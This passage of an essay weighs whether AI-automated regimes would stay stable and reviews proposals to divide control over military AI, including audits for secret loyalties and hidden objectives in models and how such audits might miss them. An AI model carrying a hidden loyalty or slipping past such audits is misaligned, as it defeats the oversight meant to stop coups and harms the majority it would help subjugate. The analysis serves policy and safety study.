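Rapid growth could make waiting dangerous as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even when both sides follow the same path. Suppose the camp with 6,000 machines grows to 12,000 in a year while the smaller one, at an earlier stage of its growth, goes from 4,000 to 6,000. The larger camp's advantage has grown from 3:2 to 2:1. The smaller camp would do better to fight at once than to wait, unless it can get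 a guarantee that the larger one will not attack later.

On the other hand, AI might help rulers keep the peace. They could watch each other for signs of treachery, and both sides would fear a war that disabled most of their machines. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) proves a theorem that makes rule by a few look fairly durable. It studies which voting rules last when people use the existing rule to decide whether to replace it. A dictatorship lasts, and so does a committee of three that decides by majority vote, under pessimistic assumptions and with ties settled in favour of the status quo. A plausible political reason for two members not to expel the third is that each would then have nobody to turn to if the other became difficult. But the theorem covers only voting, and a committee member with 4,000 machines of his own can ignore the result of a vote.

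*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2017, "I think AI has the potential to create infinitely stable dictatorships." The survey adds that advantages in AI compound over time, which makes concentrated power nearly impossible to reverse. Compounding would protect whoever was ahead, but it would also encourage everyone else to attack early. A few controllers might therefore compete violently before any lasting dictatorship emerged.

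Separating the rulers' security from the system's makes the argument over stability clearer. An automated regime could be very dangerous for the people at the top and still be almost impossible for the majority to escape. Mamluk Egypt came close to this. Most of the reasons for expecting instability, such as snap coups, backdoors and treacherous partners, suggest that one controller would replace another, not that the system would end.

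### Three answers compared

The belief that unity would be the last constraint applies Plato's claim to machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* support part of it, since both predict that automated power would remain vulnerable to rivals at the top. The belief also assumes that the ruled would gain from this rivalry, which would require a close contest. In a hypothetical population of 400,000, even if each person were worth only a hundredth of a machine, everyone together would be worth 4,000 machines, as many as the smaller camp has. A faction that was narrowly losing might then value the majority's help, as Ghosal and Proto's weaker elite did. But it would have to arm and organise very large numbers of people while its rival, and perhaps its own surveillance system, tried to stop them.

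Forethought makes the best case for the opposite view, that even a split would no longer protect the majority. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. A leader could discard his human supporters after using them, so there would soon be no partners left to split. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government. This view relies heavily on machines that can do everything, which a leader might not yet have when he seized power. It also gives too little weight to nearly even splits, in which the guard fails even if neither side wants recruits.

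On the remaining view, other constraints besides unity would survive automation. Forethought accepts this in part. It says that if the leaders of a coup controlled only one country, outside powers could stop them from entrenching themselves forever, though treaties of non-interference might protect them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a bargain in which states that give up building superintelligence are promised that nobody will interfere in their affairs. A Theban army freed Messenia's helots, but an agreement meant to keep the peace between states could remove the most likely source of such outside help for the people inside them.

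Machines might also fail or refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. Engineers could leave that room by, for example, requiring a person to confirm every attack. But a ruler who wants to hold down a hostile majority has a strong reason to buy a system without that feature, so this limit would hold only if someone else had the power to impose it.

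The rulers' own scruples might matter more than they usually have. Rulers who neither feared the majority nor needed its labour would lose little by treating it well, and powerful people sometimes give up power. Forethought mentions George Washington and most of the presidents after him, who chose not to seek a third term. But Washington gave up power to institutions that other people would defend. In a regime where partners can discard each other, the person who ends up in control is unlikely to be the most scrupulous, and his successor may be worse.

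If machines could do everything that people now do for rulers, the majority would probably gain little from most splits among the rulers, because the machines would keep guarding it and no faction would need to recruit from it. In that case, Forethought's argument is more convincing than Plato's. As long as machines cannot do everything, or a foreign state with its own machines is willing to intervene, the need for unity is one of several constraints on the rulers.

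### Dividing control over AI

Forethought proposes ways to prevent anyone from reaching that position, mainly by ensuring that no person or small group controls powerful AI alone. It suggests that governments buy military AI from several independent developers. Secret loyalties in one developer's systems then couldn't spread through the whole army, and systems from different developers could monitor each other.

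Forethought itself points out the weakness that separate contractors may all build on the same company's model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that failures in these services could hit many companies at once. The figure covers commercial use rather than weapons, but an army that wanted five independent suppliers of the best models would have trouble finding them.

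Forethought also proposes dividing command so that nobody could direct enough machines to stage a coup. Orders might pass through several officials or need the approval of several, and judges might have a veto. If five officials each had a 70% chance of approving an illegal order and decided independently, all five would approve it only about 17% of the time. A leader who chose the officials himself could make approval much more likely. Military competition also works against such checks, because getting several approvals takes time that an enemy may not allow. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* predicts that commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and perhaps cheaper, and notes that holding back may look irresponsible.

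Another proposal is to share access to the most capable systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, along with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted use of the company's next model. Without oversight, members of this group could begin to use it to gather power, and they would need far fewer conspirators than older coups did. Forethought would therefore give access to auditors, employees and legislators from different parties. Every additional user makes a leak to terrorists or foreign governments more likely, so Forethought would share AI that gives strategic advice widely, but keep military systems restricted and have several government bodies oversee them.

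Audits for secret loyalties would look for hidden aims in a model, its training data and the code that trained it. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues asked teams to find a hidden objective in a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. So audits can work, at least against a fairly simple hidden aim, but only if the developer gives auditors access to its training data.

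An auditor whose AI is weaker than the developer's might still miss a well-hidden loyalty. If one developer were far ahead of the rest, its own systems might have to do the audit, and they could have the same hidden loyalty. Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model and storing copies in several places. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty already in the model.

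Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that he could not rewrite a supplier's contract on his own, that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that many would-be usurpers act only when they have an easy chance. It also hopes for broad agreement now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This hope has the same weakness as the bargain between elites that Ghosal and Proto describe, because a leader who already expects to win has no reason to agree. The time for agreement may therefore be short.

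Dividing control could even prolong the rule of a group that already ruled a majority by force. Boix and Svolik argue that partners in a dictatorship keep their bargains when each can credibly threaten to rebel. If guarding the majority took 1,000 machines, five commanders with 2,000 each might hold one another to such a bargain for a long time, and any one of them could still guard the majority alone. Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies, where some of the people who share control are legislators and judges who answer to voters or the law.
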